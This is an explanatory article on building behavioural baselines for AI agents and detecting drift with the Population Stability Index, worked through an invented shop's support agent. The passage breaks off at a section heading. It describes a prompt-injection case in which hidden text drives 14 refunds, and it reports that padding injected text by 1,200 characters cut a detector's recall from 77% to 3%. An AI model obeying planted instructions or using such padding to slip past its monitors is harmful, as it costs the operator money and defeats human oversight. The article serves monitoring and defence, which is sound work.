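# Behavioural baselines for deployed AI agents: building, updating and retraining them, and detecting drift with the Population Stability Index

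## What is a behavioural baseline for an AI agent?

A behavioural baseline is a statistical description of how a deployed AI agent normally acts. Operators compute it from logs of the agent's past operation and compare later behaviour with it to detect when the agent starts to act differently. Computer-security researchers have profiled users and programs in this way since the 1980s, and lenders have long watched for shifts in the kind of people who apply for credit.

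Here, an agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools such as search, email or payment services. A session is one run of an agent on one task, from request to finish. A trace is the log of a session. It records the tool calls in order, with their arguments (such as an order number or refund amount), results and timings.

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent with five tools. The shop and all its figures are invented. A customer asks where a parcel is, and the agent fetches the order, looks up the carrier's delivery times and replies. The trace contains three calls (read_order, search_kb and send_reply) and covers nine seconds.

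We can learn little about what is normal from one trace. To get a baseline, the shop chooses features, which are measurements of behaviour, and computes them over many sessions. A simple feature is the share of calls that go to each tool. The agent handles 2,500 sessions a week and averages four calls per session. Over four weeks of past operation, its calls divided as follows.

| Tool | What it does | Share of calls | Calls in an average week |
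|---|---|---|---|
| search_kb | searches the shop's help articles | 35% | 3,500 |
| read_order | fetches a customer's order | 30% | 3,000 |
| send_reply | writes to the customer | 25% | 2,500 |
| issue_refund | pays money back | 6% | 600 |
| escalate | hands the case to a human employee | 4% | 400 |

Those five shares already form a limited baseline. A fuller baseline, also called a profile, would add session lengths, refund sizes and the order of calls.

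### Single sessions and whole periods

Operators use a baseline in two ways. They can check whether a single session's trace resembles past traces. A call or session that is unusual under the baseline is called an anomaly. They can also compare behaviour across many sessions in a reference window, the past period from which the baseline comes, with behaviour in a current window, such as the last week. A change in the distribution of behaviour between the two windows is called drift.

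Each check can miss what the other finds. Suppose a customer's message contains hidden text telling the agent to repeat a refund, and the agent calls issue_refund 14 times for one order. No session in the reference window had more than one refund call, so a check on single sessions flags this one immediately. A check on weekly totals misses it, because the refund share of all calls rises only from 6.0% to about 6.1%, and that share moves by about 0.2 percentage points by chance in an ordinary week.

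Suppose instead that the supplier of the language model replaces it with a newer version, and the agent starts resolving more complaints with refunds. It used to escalate 400 cases a week, but now it escalates 100 and refunds the other 300 customers. In each of those 300 sessions, the agent reads the order, refunds an ordinary amount and replies, as it did in 24% of sessions in the reference window. No sensible check on single sessions would flag any of them. Comparing periods easily reveals the change, because weekly refunds have risen from 600 to 900, and if sessions are independent, chance would typically move that number by only about 21.

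A rise in refunds above the baseline is not enough to identify the cause. A bad batch of kettles would increase refunds even if the agent treated each complaint as before.

### Usual, permitted and correct

A baseline describes what an agent usually does. A written rule determines whether an action is permitted. In a test of output quality, a person or program checks whether the agent's answers are correct by comparing them with a known standard. Baselines, rules and quality tests are easy to confuse, partly because vendors often sell them together.

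A common form of rule is the allow-list, which Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) defines as a short written list of the systems, data and actions an agent may touch. Software outside the agent enforces the list, so it still holds when the agent misbehaves. For the support agent, a rule of one refund per order would have blocked the 14-refund session at the second call, without any statistics. A team should write such a rule where it can, because the rule prevents the payment, while a baseline alert typically leads someone to review it afterwards. But rules cover only what someone anticipated, and few shops would think to write one about how many complaints may end in a refund rather than an escalation.

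Many organisations have not written even the obvious rules for their agents. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported by Help Net Security, only a quarter chose explicit limits on what an agent may do as one of their two main controls. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says it is hard to decide what a new agent should be allowed to do, so organisations put off setting limits until they understand it better, and seldom get round to it. A baseline could help, since it records which systems and tools the agent uses. Somebody still has to read that record critically. If the agent has been opening customer files it should never have had access to, the baseline will include that access, and a team that copies the baseline into an allow-list will approve it.

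Behaviour can also be normal but wrong. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the help article. The agent still searches the articles, reads the order and tells customers they have 30 days. Its calls, their sequence and their timings all match the baseline because the agent hasn't changed. Only a check of the answers themselves would catch the error.

A session can also be unusual and correct. Suppose a company orders 40 gift boxes for 40 employees, the carrier loses them all, and the office manager writes in. The agent calls read_order 40 times, where the average session has 1.2 such calls, and then escalates, as it should with a claim of that size. Someone who investigates an alert on this session will spend time on it and find nothing wrong. Monitoring people has the same problem. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent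 behavior while they're still defining normal* cites a healthcare security leader who described authorised users who log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A system that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious will flag these users even when they are just doing their jobs.

So an alert from a baseline is a reason to investigate, and a lack of alerts is weak evidence that the agent is doing well.

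### Where the idea comes from

In computer security, the approach goes back to Dorothy Denning's 1987 intrusion-detection model. A system of this type keeps a historical profile of each user, matches new entries in the computer's audit log to the right profile, updates the profile when necessary and reports anomalies. This approach was attractive because it might detect attacks nobody had seen before. The main alternative, misuse detection, looks only for known patterns of intrusion.

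In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) profiled programs instead of users. They built the profiles from system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. They profiled only programs that run with full rights over the machine, partly because such programs are dangerous when they go wrong and partly because their behaviour is limited in range and fairly stable over time.

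The method is simple enough to do by hand. It slides a short window along a trace of normal operation and records, for each call, which calls came one place later, two places later and so on. It then slides the same window along a new trace and counts the pairs of calls that are not in the record. In the paper's worked example, the normal trace has eight calls and the window extends three places ahead. Changing one call in the middle produces four pairs that are not in the record, out of a possible 18, which is a mismatch of 22%.

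For the mail program sendmail, Forrest and colleagues wrote 112 test messages that covered as many normal variations as they could think of. The messages produced over 1.5 million system calls but a database of only about 1,500 entries, and sendmail's behaviour varied much less than the researchers had expected. When they compared normal traces of other programs with the sendmail database, using sequences of six calls, roughly 5% to 32% of the pairs of calls did not match. The method also detected several common intrusions against sendmail and the printing program lpr. The results were preliminary, and the researchers set no alert threshold, so the mismatch counts do not give a false-alarm rate for live use.

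Much of the paper applies to agents almost unchanged, because a sequence of tool calls has the same form as a sequence of system calls. The paper also covers the difference between permitted and usual behaviour. Fink, Levitt and Ko had earlier defined normal behaviour by formally specifying the operations a program may perform, whereas Forrest and colleagues defined it by tracing normal runs. They warned that too narrow a definition of normal produces many false alarms, while too broad a one lets through unacceptable activity. They also ignored the arguments of each call, so a baseline built that way for the support agent would treat a refund of €5 and a refund of €5,000 as the same event.

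The method worked on sendmail because sendmail does much the same thing every time. An agent may be less stable, because it chooses its own steps and can take several routes through the same task. Its normal traces should therefore be more varied, which would make an odd one harder to pick out.

Commercial products later returned to profiling people, under the name user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), where "entity" covers machines and service accounts. These products learn which systems each account uses, when it signs in and how much data it handles, and flag significant departures. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by the field chief information security officer of the UEBA vendor Exabeam, argues that agents need their own baselines because those built for people are misleading when applied to agents. Activity at three in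 the morning may be suspicious for an employee but not for an agent that works around the clock. It is also normal for an agent to contact dozens of services within seconds.

Exabeam's argument is sound within its limits, though the company has a product to sell. Its agent profiles, as SiliconANGLE (2026) described them, track the volume of requests, the number of tokens (the units of text a language model processes), tool calls, web sessions and outbound activity. These are recognisably UEBA features with a few additions for language models. The claim that Exabeam was the first to apply UEBA to AI agents comes from one of its own executives, quoted in BetaNews' *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents*.

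The other lineage comes from credit scoring. A lender builds a scoring formula from the records of past applicants, and the formula is dependable only while new applicants resemble the old ones. Lenders therefore compare the distribution of scores among recent applicants with the distribution in the original sample. They are checking whether the population has shifted, not whether any one applicant is suspicious. The Population Stability Index (PSI), a standard measure of drift covered in a later section, comes from this practice, while most methods for finding anomalies in agents come from security.

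### How far practice has come

The most direct evidence on how many organisations keep baselines for their agents, and how well they think they do it, comes from a survey by Abnormal AI, a security vendor. The survey covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees, and the results were released in November 2026. Abnormal AI has an obvious interest in the answers. One of its products builds a behavioural baseline for each AI tool and agent in a customer's organisation and flags deviations, according to Help Net Security's *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats* (2026).

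Abnormal AI reports that 46% of survey respondents said they were "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. According to Help Net Security, about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective. That leaves only around one in seven in between, which is surprising if organisations develop this skill gradually. Perhaps some firms have started and others have not. Respondents may also have had different things in mind, since a count of an agent's sign-ins and a full profile of its tool calls could both be called a baseline. The survey collected opinions and did not test any detectors, so it cannot show whether either explanation is right.

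Other answers suggest that some of the confidence is misplaced. IT Brew reports that 87% of respondents to the same survey said behavioural baselining was mostly or comprehensively operational in their organisation. But only about half said they maintained a baseline for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. Baselines for API integrations (software connections between systems) and service accounts were no more common than those for AI agents. Many respondents who called their baselining operational were probably thinking of baselines for human users.

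The obstacles respondents named most often were false positives (alerts on behaviour that turns out to be fine) and difficulty defining normal activity. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had trouble defining normal agent behaviour; the difference from the 46% above probably reflects a different question. Patricia Titus, Abnormal AI's field chief information security officer, told IT Brew that organisations lack an inventory of their agents and governance over them, and that current detection tools focus more on human behaviour. False positives also take time to investigate. Just over half of respondents said they typically need at least four hours to investigate and remediate a behavioural anomaly after detecting it, though that figure includes anomalies that don't involve AI.

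Even so, when asked where they would invest most in behavioural monitoring over the next two years, 43% of respondents chose AI agents. The next most common answer was API integrations, at 14%.

A more basic obstacle is that many organisations lack complete traces of what their agents do, and without those they cannot compute what an agent normally does. In the survey of 1,100 decision-makers, Help Net Security found that 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a stricter question from Salt Labs, part of another security vendor, which asked more than 380 professionals whether they could consistently trace the complete path of every agent, from the initial instruction through tools to outcome. Only 12.5% could. All these figures are self-reported, and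 they evidently depend a great deal on how the question is worded.

Even a full list of actions may not be enough. In Help Net Security's account of the survey, one software company's security chief gives the example of AI activity that lasts 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team can see the network traffic but still struggle to tell which agent produced it. A record that an agent opened a file also doesn't show whether it had a reason to, which depends on what somebody asked it to do and whose permissions it was using. This context is easy to supply for the support agent, because every session opens with the customer's message. An agent started by another agent, several layers down, may have no such message in its log unless somebody has arranged to keep it.

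## How is a baseline computed from an agent's past operation?

To compute a baseline, an operator chooses the features to measure and decides which sessions share a profile. The operator then picks a past period, removes the sessions that should not count as normal, estimates the distribution of each feature, and sets some sessions aside for choosing alert thresholds. The choices of features, sessions and period affect what the baseline can detect more than the arithmetic does, which is mostly simple.

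Suppose the invented shop also opens a support desk for business customers and runs the same agent there with the same five tools. Business customers tend to write once about several orders, so a session at this desk averages 20 tool calls, compared with four at the consumer desk. In its first four weeks, the business desk handled 500 usable sessions containing 10,000 calls. These numbers are also made up to illustrate the methods.

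### Choosing the features

Most operators can start with the share of calls that go to each tool, because this requires logging only the tool's name. Other features require more logging and capture different aspects of the agent's behaviour.

| Feature | What a change can reveal | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls per tool | The agent prefers a different tool or has stopped using one | Tool names |
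| Transitions between tools | The agent skips or reorders steps, such as refunding before it reads the order | Tool names in order, with a session identifier |
| Calls per session | Loops, retries, or giving up early | A session identifier |
| Arguments | Unusual amounts, recipients or files | Argument values, or numbers derived from them |
| Data volume | Bulk reading or export of data | The size of each request and result |
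| Duration | Slow or failing tools, or extra work per task | Start and end times |
| Tokens | Longer inputs or outputs, and so higher costs | Token counts for each model call |
| Escalation rate | The agent keeps cases it used to hand over, or the reverse | A record of each handover |
| Output embeddings | A change in the subject or wording of replies | The text, and an embedding model that stays the same |

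AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* also suggests the number of reasoning iterations and the share of tasks the agent completes.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Operators can cluster embeddings into groups and count the items in each. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that does this for every step an agent takes, whether a message, a tool call or a result, and assigns each new step to the nearest existing group. The share of steps in each group then works as a feature, like the share of calls per tool. The groups have to stay fixed between the two windows for the shares to be comparable, but Dar warns that old groups can fit new behaviour badly.

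Published tests give some idea of which features are most informative, but they used detectors trained on sessions already labelled as normal or attacked, whereas a baseline is usually built from normal sessions alone. The researchers scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

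Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested detectors on a dataset with 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions. A detector that used tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for the arguments scored 0.64. One that used embeddings of the arguments and responses instead scored 0.917. The attacks mostly replaced the arguments or falsified the responses without changing the choice of tools, so features that ignore content gave little sign of them. A shop that logs only tool names would likewise miss a refund sent to the wrong account. Even with embeddings, the detector missed many small substitutions. In one test run, it caught only 37% of the 57 attacks that altered arguments alone. The gap between 0.64 and 0.917 may also overstate the benefit of embeddings, because all the attacked sessions came from one language model and the normal ones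 came from eight. Zavrak acknowledges that the detector may have partly learned that model's style.

Features without content did better in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), which used synthetic sessions where planted instructions redirect the agent towards an attacker's goal. Ten behavioural features that name no tool, such as session length and the variety of tools used, scored 0.830. Adding counts of calls to each tool raised the score to 0.879, and a neural network that also read the order of calls reached 0.936. Tool use was more informative here, probably because a hijacked agent often has to do something different to serve the attacker.

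But tool-based features depend on the set of tools staying the same. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of about half the tools called, adding tool counts no longer helped. With every name hidden, the neural network's score fell to 0.674, while the score for the ten features that name no tool stayed at 0.830. A baseline should therefore include some features that don't name tools, so that it remains somewhat useful when the operator adds or renames tools.

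Operators should also consider who controls a feature. In the simplest detector, the average length of tool results carried the most weight, and an attacker who plants text in those results can change their length. Adding 1,200 characters to the planted text cut the recall of the detector with tool counts from 77% to 3%. The researchers didn't check whether the longer text would still hijack an agent. Attacked sessions also had shorter tool results in the first dataset but slightly longer ones in a second. Data volume is still worth measuring, but a normal value offers little reassurance if an outsider can control it.

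An operator's logging defaults also affect what it can measure. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common names for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the name of each tool called, but makes arguments and results opt-in and warns that they may contain sensitive information. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, and input and output tokens. An operator using the defaults could therefore compute tool shares, transitions and durations, but not refund sizes or embeddings.

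The shop can fill that gap without storing every customer message. It could log only the refund amount and whether the receiving account matches the order. If the supplier does not disclose the agent's prompts or reasoning, the operator can record tool calls at the gateway, the software that relays them to the tools. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses this approach and needs only each tool's inputs and outputs and the order of the calls.

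OpenTelemetry still lists these agent fields as in development, so their names may change. If an update renames the token field, the token count will appear to fall to zero, and an operator could mistake the logging change for a change in the agent.

### Choosing whose behaviour to profile

An operator can keep a profile for each instance (one running copy of the agent), each role (all the copies that do the same job), or each type of task. Security products that profile people usually keep one profile per account, which works because an employee tends to keep the same account for years.

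In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argued that profiles designed for people fail on agents. An agent's identity may be too short-lived to build up a history. Its behaviour is non-deterministic, so it can do the same task differently each time. It often has broad privileges, so a wide range of actions is legitimate. A harmful change may also lie in the sequence of actions, even when each action looks normal. The Alliance gave reasons to expect these profiles to fail but did not measure how often they do, and its data come largely from security vendors, many of which sell products for this problem.

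An operator can keep profiles for roles and tasks instead of identities, which works well for short-lived agents. A copy of the agent that runs for two minutes has no history, but the shop can compare it with 500 earlier sessions in the same role. Forrest and colleagues did much the same in 1996, when they compared each run of sendmail with one database for the whole program. This only works if every trace records the role, and logs often lack such labels. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, notes in its documentation that the coding agent Claude Code records the tool name and conversation but not an agent name, which the operator has to add.

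Evidence on non-determinism is limited. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes each run with 20 to 40 measurements, including each tool's share of calls and the number of steps. It argues that an agent with fixed tools and instructions shows a characteristic pattern that varies little between runs, even though the text differs each time. In preliminary experiments, the measurements were so strongly correlated that three to eight dimensions could summarise them. Having fewer dimensions makes a profile easier to manage, but runs can still vary widely along them.

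A profile can also record short sequences of calls that recur in normal history, much as Forrest and colleagues did with system calls. A session can then look normal without following one fixed order.

Broad privileges are harder to handle. If an agent uses only a small part of what it is allowed to do, a profile of its actual use is much narrower than its permissions. Suppose the support agent can refund any order in the shop's history but has only ever refunded orders from the last 90 days. A refund on a three-year-old order would then stand out. But if an attacker obtains a refund on a recent order for an ordinary amount, neither a role profile nor a task profile will show anything wrong. Zavrak's 0.64 for detection without content supports the Alliance on this point.

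A profile can also include the order of tool calls. Reading that order helped in Abbasi and colleagues' test, which suggests that it is worth including, at least while the tools stay the same. The Alliance's argument is therefore strong against applying a profile of an employee's sign-ins to an agent, but much weaker against profiling a role by its tool calls and their order.

Whether to split further by task depends mainly on how much data there is. Tasks seem to have their own patterns of tool use. Zavrak's detector without content scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in both training and test data, but only 0.640 on tasks it had never seen, which suggests it had learned which tools belonged to which task. A separate profile for each task could use those patterns, and it would flag a refund in a delivery query sooner than a profile of the whole desk would. But if the business desk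 has ten equally common tasks, each profile is built from only 50 sessions. Somebody also has to label the tasks, and it should not be the agent, because a hijacked agent could choose whichever label best fits its actions.

Separate profiles for the shop's two desks are clearly worthwhile. The consumer desk never had more than one refund in a session, while the business desk, where one session covers several orders, averaged 1.6 refunds per session. A joint profile would make three refunds to one consumer look less unusual than they are.

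### Choosing the reference window

The reference window needs enough sessions for reliable estimates and enough calendar time to include the agent's regular work. A busy agent might complete 500 sessions on a Monday morning, but those sessions would include none of its weekend work.

A few hundred sessions give a usable estimate of how often a common behaviour occurs. If 150 of the 500 sessions at the business desk include an escalation, the estimated share is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The shop would need four times as many sessions to halve that margin.

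Rare behaviour needs much more history. Say no session in the window included a refund to a customer in Norway. If such refunds occur in a share *p* of sessions, and sessions are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing none is about 3/*n*, or 0.6% with 500 sessions. The desk handles about 125 sessions a week, so an event absent from the baseline could still turn up three times in the next four weeks without any change in behaviour. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 sessions, or 24 weeks. Here *n* must count sessions, not calls, because calls within one session depend on each other.

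An action's first appearance is therefore a poor reason to declare an emergency, unless the action would be serious even once. An agent's first use of a new tool for exporting the customer database deserves attention, unlike its first Norwegian refund.

An agent's activity follows the schedule of the organisation it serves, so the choice of dates affects the baseline. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* recommends a representative period that includes busy times, quiet times and seasonal variation. Suppose the shop's business customers ask for statements on the last day of each month, and the agent reads every order to prepare them. A four-week baseline window from 2 to 29 March contains no month-end, so the jump in read_order calls on 31 March will trigger an alert even though the work is routine.

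To avoid this, the shop can use a window longer than the two to four weeks AWS suggests for a first agent baseline, though even two full months would contain only two month-ends. It could instead give statements their own task profile, built from older month-end sessions or test runs. It shouldn't switch off all monitoring on the last day of the month, because an unusual payment would be easiest to miss among the extra work.

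But a longer window is also more likely to include a change to the agent. Suppose the language model changes halfway through and the refund share of calls jumps from 4% to 12%. If the two halves have equal numbers of calls, the baseline share is 8%, which matches neither version. The shop should start the window after the last major change to the model, instructions or tools, even if that leaves fewer sessions. Recording the agent's version and the model with each trace makes this possible.

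### Cleaning the first baseline

Everything in the window counts as normal behaviour, including faults. The business desk logged 540 sessions in its four weeks, and the shop removed 40 before computing the baseline. Twelve were tests by the shop's own staff, and in three the agent had paid the same refund twice. The other 25 came from an afternoon when the order database was down, and in each one the agent tried read_order 60 times and did nothing else.

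Leaving in just the outage sessions, which are only 5% of the total, would have added 1,500 calls to the baseline, raising the share for read_order from 30% to 39% and lowering search_kb from 40% to 35%. The rise in read_order during the next database failure would then look smaller than it was, and a return to normal would look like drift.

The shop found these sessions through its records of outages, tests and disputed payments. It did not delete sessions merely because they looked unusual. A case like the 40 lost gift boxes is strange but legitimate, and similar ones will happen again. If a team removes every unusual session from the window, the baseline becomes too narrow and ordinary variation triggers alerts. Each removal should have a cause the team can write down.

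Not every fault leaves such a record, so somebody should also read a random sample of sessions. If reviewers check 100 sessions and find no faults, then by the same 3/*n* rule, up to about 3% of sessions could still be faulty, or 15 of the 500. That would be tolerable for an estimate of average session length, but less so if the 15 sessions leaked customer data.

The worst case is a fault or attack that began before the baseline window and never stopped, because a baseline built from the agent's own history cannot reveal it, however carefully the shop estimates the distributions. Detecting it requires comparing the agent with an outside standard, such as the written refund rules or test runs in a controlled environment. A good time to do this is when building the first baseline, because the team has to look closely at the traces anyway.

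### Estimating the distributions

For tool shares, estimation only requires counting. The 500 clean sessions at the business desk give the following baseline.

| Tool | Calls | Share of calls | Average calls per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_kb | 4,000 | 40% | 8.0 |
| read_order | 3,000 | 30% | 6.0 |
| send_reply | 2,000 | 20% | 4.0 |
| issue_refund | 800 | 8% | 1.6 |
| escalate | 200 | 2% | 0.4 |

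A quantity such as refund size has no natural categories, so the operator must divide it into bins. Quantile bins each hold the same number of reference observations. The shop sorts its 800 refunds by amount and cuts the list into ten groups of 80. Suppose the top group starts at €140 and the largest refund was €2,000. Ten bins of equal width would each span €200, and over 90% of refunds would fall into the lowest one. Quantile bins are narrower where refunds are more common, so they show more detail there. The shop keeps the edges fixed and leaves the top bin open, so it also includes a refund of €5,000. If nothing changes, each bin should receive about 10% of later refunds.

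Repeated values can prevent an equal split. If 150 of the 800 refunds are goodwill payments of exactly €5, no bin boundary can separate them, so they should have their own bin.

Some checks need a typical value and a typical spread instead of bins. The mean and standard deviation are poor choices for quantities with a long tail, such as duration, because a few extreme sessions can dominate both. The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) are much less sensitive to extreme sessions. The MAD is the median of the values' distances from their median.

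Suppose seven sessions last 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 70 and 900 seconds. The mean is 174 seconds and the standard deviation is about 320, so a later session of 400 seconds is less than one standard deviation above the mean and looks unremarkable. The median is 55 seconds. The distances from the median are 15, 10, 5, 0, 5, 15 and 845, so the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 10. Analysts commonly multiply the MAD by 1.48 to make it comparable with a standard deviation for bell-shaped data, which gives 14.8 here. The 400-second session is about 23 times that distance above the median.

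A score of 23 overstates how unusual the session is, because some long sessions are normal when durations have a long tail. Taking logarithms of the durations first reduces the score to about 7, which still stands out. The MAD also fails when more than half of the values are identical. At the business desk, at least 300 of the 500 sessions have no escalation, so the median and the MAD are both zero. The share of sessions with an escalation is a better baseline for the shop to use there.

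#### The order of calls

An operator can describe the order of an agent's tool calls with a transition matrix. For each tool, the operator counts how often the agent called each tool next, then divides each count by the total for that row. In the shop's matrix, each row shows what followed a call to the tool on the left.

| After a call to | search_kb | read_order | send_reply | issue_refund | escalate | session ends |
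|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_kb | 47% | 16% | 27% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| read_order | 62% | 10% | 8% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| send_reply | 8% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 22% |
| issue_refund | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| escalate | 0% | 50% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

Every refund directly followed either a search or the reading of an order. If the agent started issuing refunds straight after its replies, with no lookup in between, the overall refund share might stay at 8% while this table changed. A transition that never occurred in the 500 sessions can still be legitimate, so the shop should replace its zero with a small probability.

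Such a change can be limited to a few transitions between tools. *EATS* (2026), a study of medical agents, gave an agent evidence about how reliable its tools were in each case. The probability that the agent called the tool Cls right after the tool Vqa then fell from 0.29 to 0.16. It more often called Vqa again instead, and no other transition probability changed by as much as 0.05. This change was deliberate, but an unwanted one could also affect only a few transitions.

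This kind of matrix accounts for only the previous step, so it can miss a harmful sequence of three or four calls in which each step is common on its own.

The number of cells grows with the square of the number of tools. *SafetyDrift* (2026) estimated a matrix for five levels of risk, from safe to violation. It had 2,375 transitions from 285 traces, which gave an average of 95 for each of the 25 cells. An agent with 20 tools has 400 cells, so the shop's 10,000 calls would average about 25 per cell, with far fewer in the rare ones. Grouping tools into broader kinds, such as reading, writing and paying, makes the estimates steadier but hides changes within a group.

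#### Time of day

An agent's normal session rate depends on the time of day and week, because most customers are active only at certain hours. At the business desk, 400 of the 500 sessions began in weekday office hours, which make up 160 hours of the four weeks. The other 100 were spread over 512 hours. The normal rate is 2.5 sessions an hour in office hours and about 0.2 at other times, so three sessions in an hour would be ordinary on a Tuesday morning but about 15 times the usual rate on a Sunday night. If the shop used a single average of 0.7 sessions an hour, it would get many pointless alerts on weekdays and underestimate the change on Sunday.

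This baseline can support separate estimates for two or three blocks of time at most. Hourly estimates would be more precise in theory, but 500 sessions provide only about three for each of the 168 hours in a week. Features other than volume may also need separate estimates for each block if customers ask for different things at different times.

#### New agents

A new instance has too few sessions for a profile of its own. The operator can start from the profile of its role and let the instance's own data gradually take over:

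estimated share = (count + *a* × role share) / (*n* + *a*)

Here *n* is the number of calls the instance has made, and *count* is how many of them went to the tool. The constant *a* is the number of calls that the role's average behaviour counts for.

Suppose the shop starts a new copy of the agent for its Belgian business customers. The copy issues no refunds in its first 50 calls. The raw estimate is 0%, which would make the first refund look unprecedented, but 50 calls are only two or three sessions. With a role share of 8% and *a* = 100, the estimate is (0 + 8)/(50 + 100), or 5.3%. If the copy has issued 20 refunds after 1,000 calls, the estimate is 2.5%, close to its raw rate of 2%.

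The right value of *a* depends on how similar the existing copies are. If they all have refund shares between 7% and 9%, the role predicts a copy's share well and *a* can be large. If their shares range from 2% to 20%, *a* should be small. A large *a* also makes the estimate slower to reflect the copy's own behaviour, so a copy with faulty instructions may look normal for longer. The shop should therefore also compare the copy's raw counts with the role. Pooling doesn't help with the first agent in a new role, because there is no data from other copies to pool.

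### Holding back data for thresholds

Sessions used to compute a baseline tend to look more normal against it than new sessions do. If the shop sets its alert threshold on the same 500 sessions, it will probably get more false alarms in use than it expected. It needs to set the threshold on normal sessions that it left out of the baseline.

A threshold can miss its target even when nothing has changed. Abbasi and colleagues set a threshold for their neural network to catch 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data, but it caught 68% of those in new data from the same source. A shop with no examples of attacks would instead use normal sessions to set a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate, but the rate on new sessions can also differ from the one chosen.

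The division should keep each session whole, because calls from one session resemble each other. The held-back sessions should usually be the most recent ones, since in live use the baseline is always compared with later sessions. Whether they should also contain new tasks depends on the agent. Zavrak's detector without content did far worse on unseen tasks, but Abbasi and colleagues found no clear loss for theirs, probably because all the tasks in each domain of their data used the same set of tools. The business desk's tasks also all share the same five tools, though the shop would be wise to test the baseline on new tasks.

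The shop could hold back the roughly 125 sessions from its fifth week, clean them in the same way as the rest, and score each one against the baseline. That is enough to estimate the score that 2% of normal sessions exceed, although the estimate would depend on only two or three sessions. To estimate the score that one normal session in a thousand exceeds, the shop would need to hold back several thousand sessions.

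## How does the Population Stability Index measure drift?

With a baseline in place, the shop needs a way to measure how far a later week has moved from it. The Population Stability Index (PSI) does this by comparing shares. The shop counts its observations in bins, where a bin is either a category, such as a tool, or a range of values, such as sessions lasting 60 to 90 seconds. For each bin, it takes the baseline share *q* and the current share *p* and calculates:

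PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*)

Σ means adding up the results for all bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. PSI is zero if every share matches the baseline, and it rises without limit as the shares move apart. Base-10 logarithms would divide every value by about 2.3, so anyone comparing PSI values from two programs should check that both use natural logarithms.

Suppose the agent at the shop's business desk makes 2,500 calls in a later week. It searches the help articles less than before, and it refunds and escalates more.

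| Tool | Baseline share *q* | Current share *p* | *p* − *q* | ln(*p*/*q*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_kb | 40% | 35% | −0.05 | −0.134 | 0.0067 |
| read_order | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| send_reply | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| issue_refund | 8% | 12% | 0.04 | 0.405 | 0.0162 |
| escalate | 2% | 3% | 0.01 | 0.405 | 0.0041 |
| **Total (PSI)** | | | | | **0.027** |

No contribution can be negative. If a tool's share has risen, *p* − *q* is positive, and so is the logarithm, because *p*/*q* is above 1. If the share has fallen, both factors are negative and their product is positive. A rise in one tool's share therefore can't cancel out a fall in another's. If the shop just added up the differences between the shares, the total would always be zero, because both sets of shares sum to 100%.

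Each contribution depends on both the absolute and the relative change. Refunds and escalations both rose by half, so the logarithm is the same for both, but refunds contribute four times as much because their share rose by four percentage points instead of one. For the same absolute change, a rarely used tool contributes more. The rise in escalations from 2% to 3% adds 0.0041, while a rise in searches from 40% to 41% would add only 0.0002.

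### The two divergences that make up PSI

PSI is the sum of two Kullback-Leibler divergences. This divergence is a standard measure in information theory of how much one distribution differs from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*)

For any call in the current week, ln(*p*/*q*) measures how much more likely that call was under the current shares than under the baseline. It is positive for a refund, which has become more common, and negative for a search. Its average over all the week's calls is the divergence of the current week from the baseline, about 0.0141 in the example. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.0129. The result differs because the average is then weighted by the baseline's shares.

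Adding them gives PSI. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, show this by expanding the formula:

Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*) = Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) − Σ *q* × ln(*p*/*q*)

Since −ln(*p*/*q*) equals ln(*q*/*p*), the last part is the divergence of the baseline from the current week. In the example, the two divergences, 0.0141 and 0.0129, add up to 0.027. Statisticians call this sum the Jeffreys divergence, after Harold Jeffreys, who introduced it in the 1940s. *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (Burakov and Sudjianto, 2026) points out that PSI therefore has that divergence's known properties. It is never negative, it has the same value whichever distribution comes first, and it is zero only when the two distributions match.

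Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, explains that the half of PSI weighted by current behaviour is sensitive to new behaviour, while the half weighted by the baseline is sensitive to old behaviour that disappears. Including both is useful because an agent can drift in either way. But PSI doesn't show the direction of a change, because a rise in refunds from 8% to 12% adds exactly as much to the index as a fall from 12% to 8%.

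### Lewis's readings and the worked example

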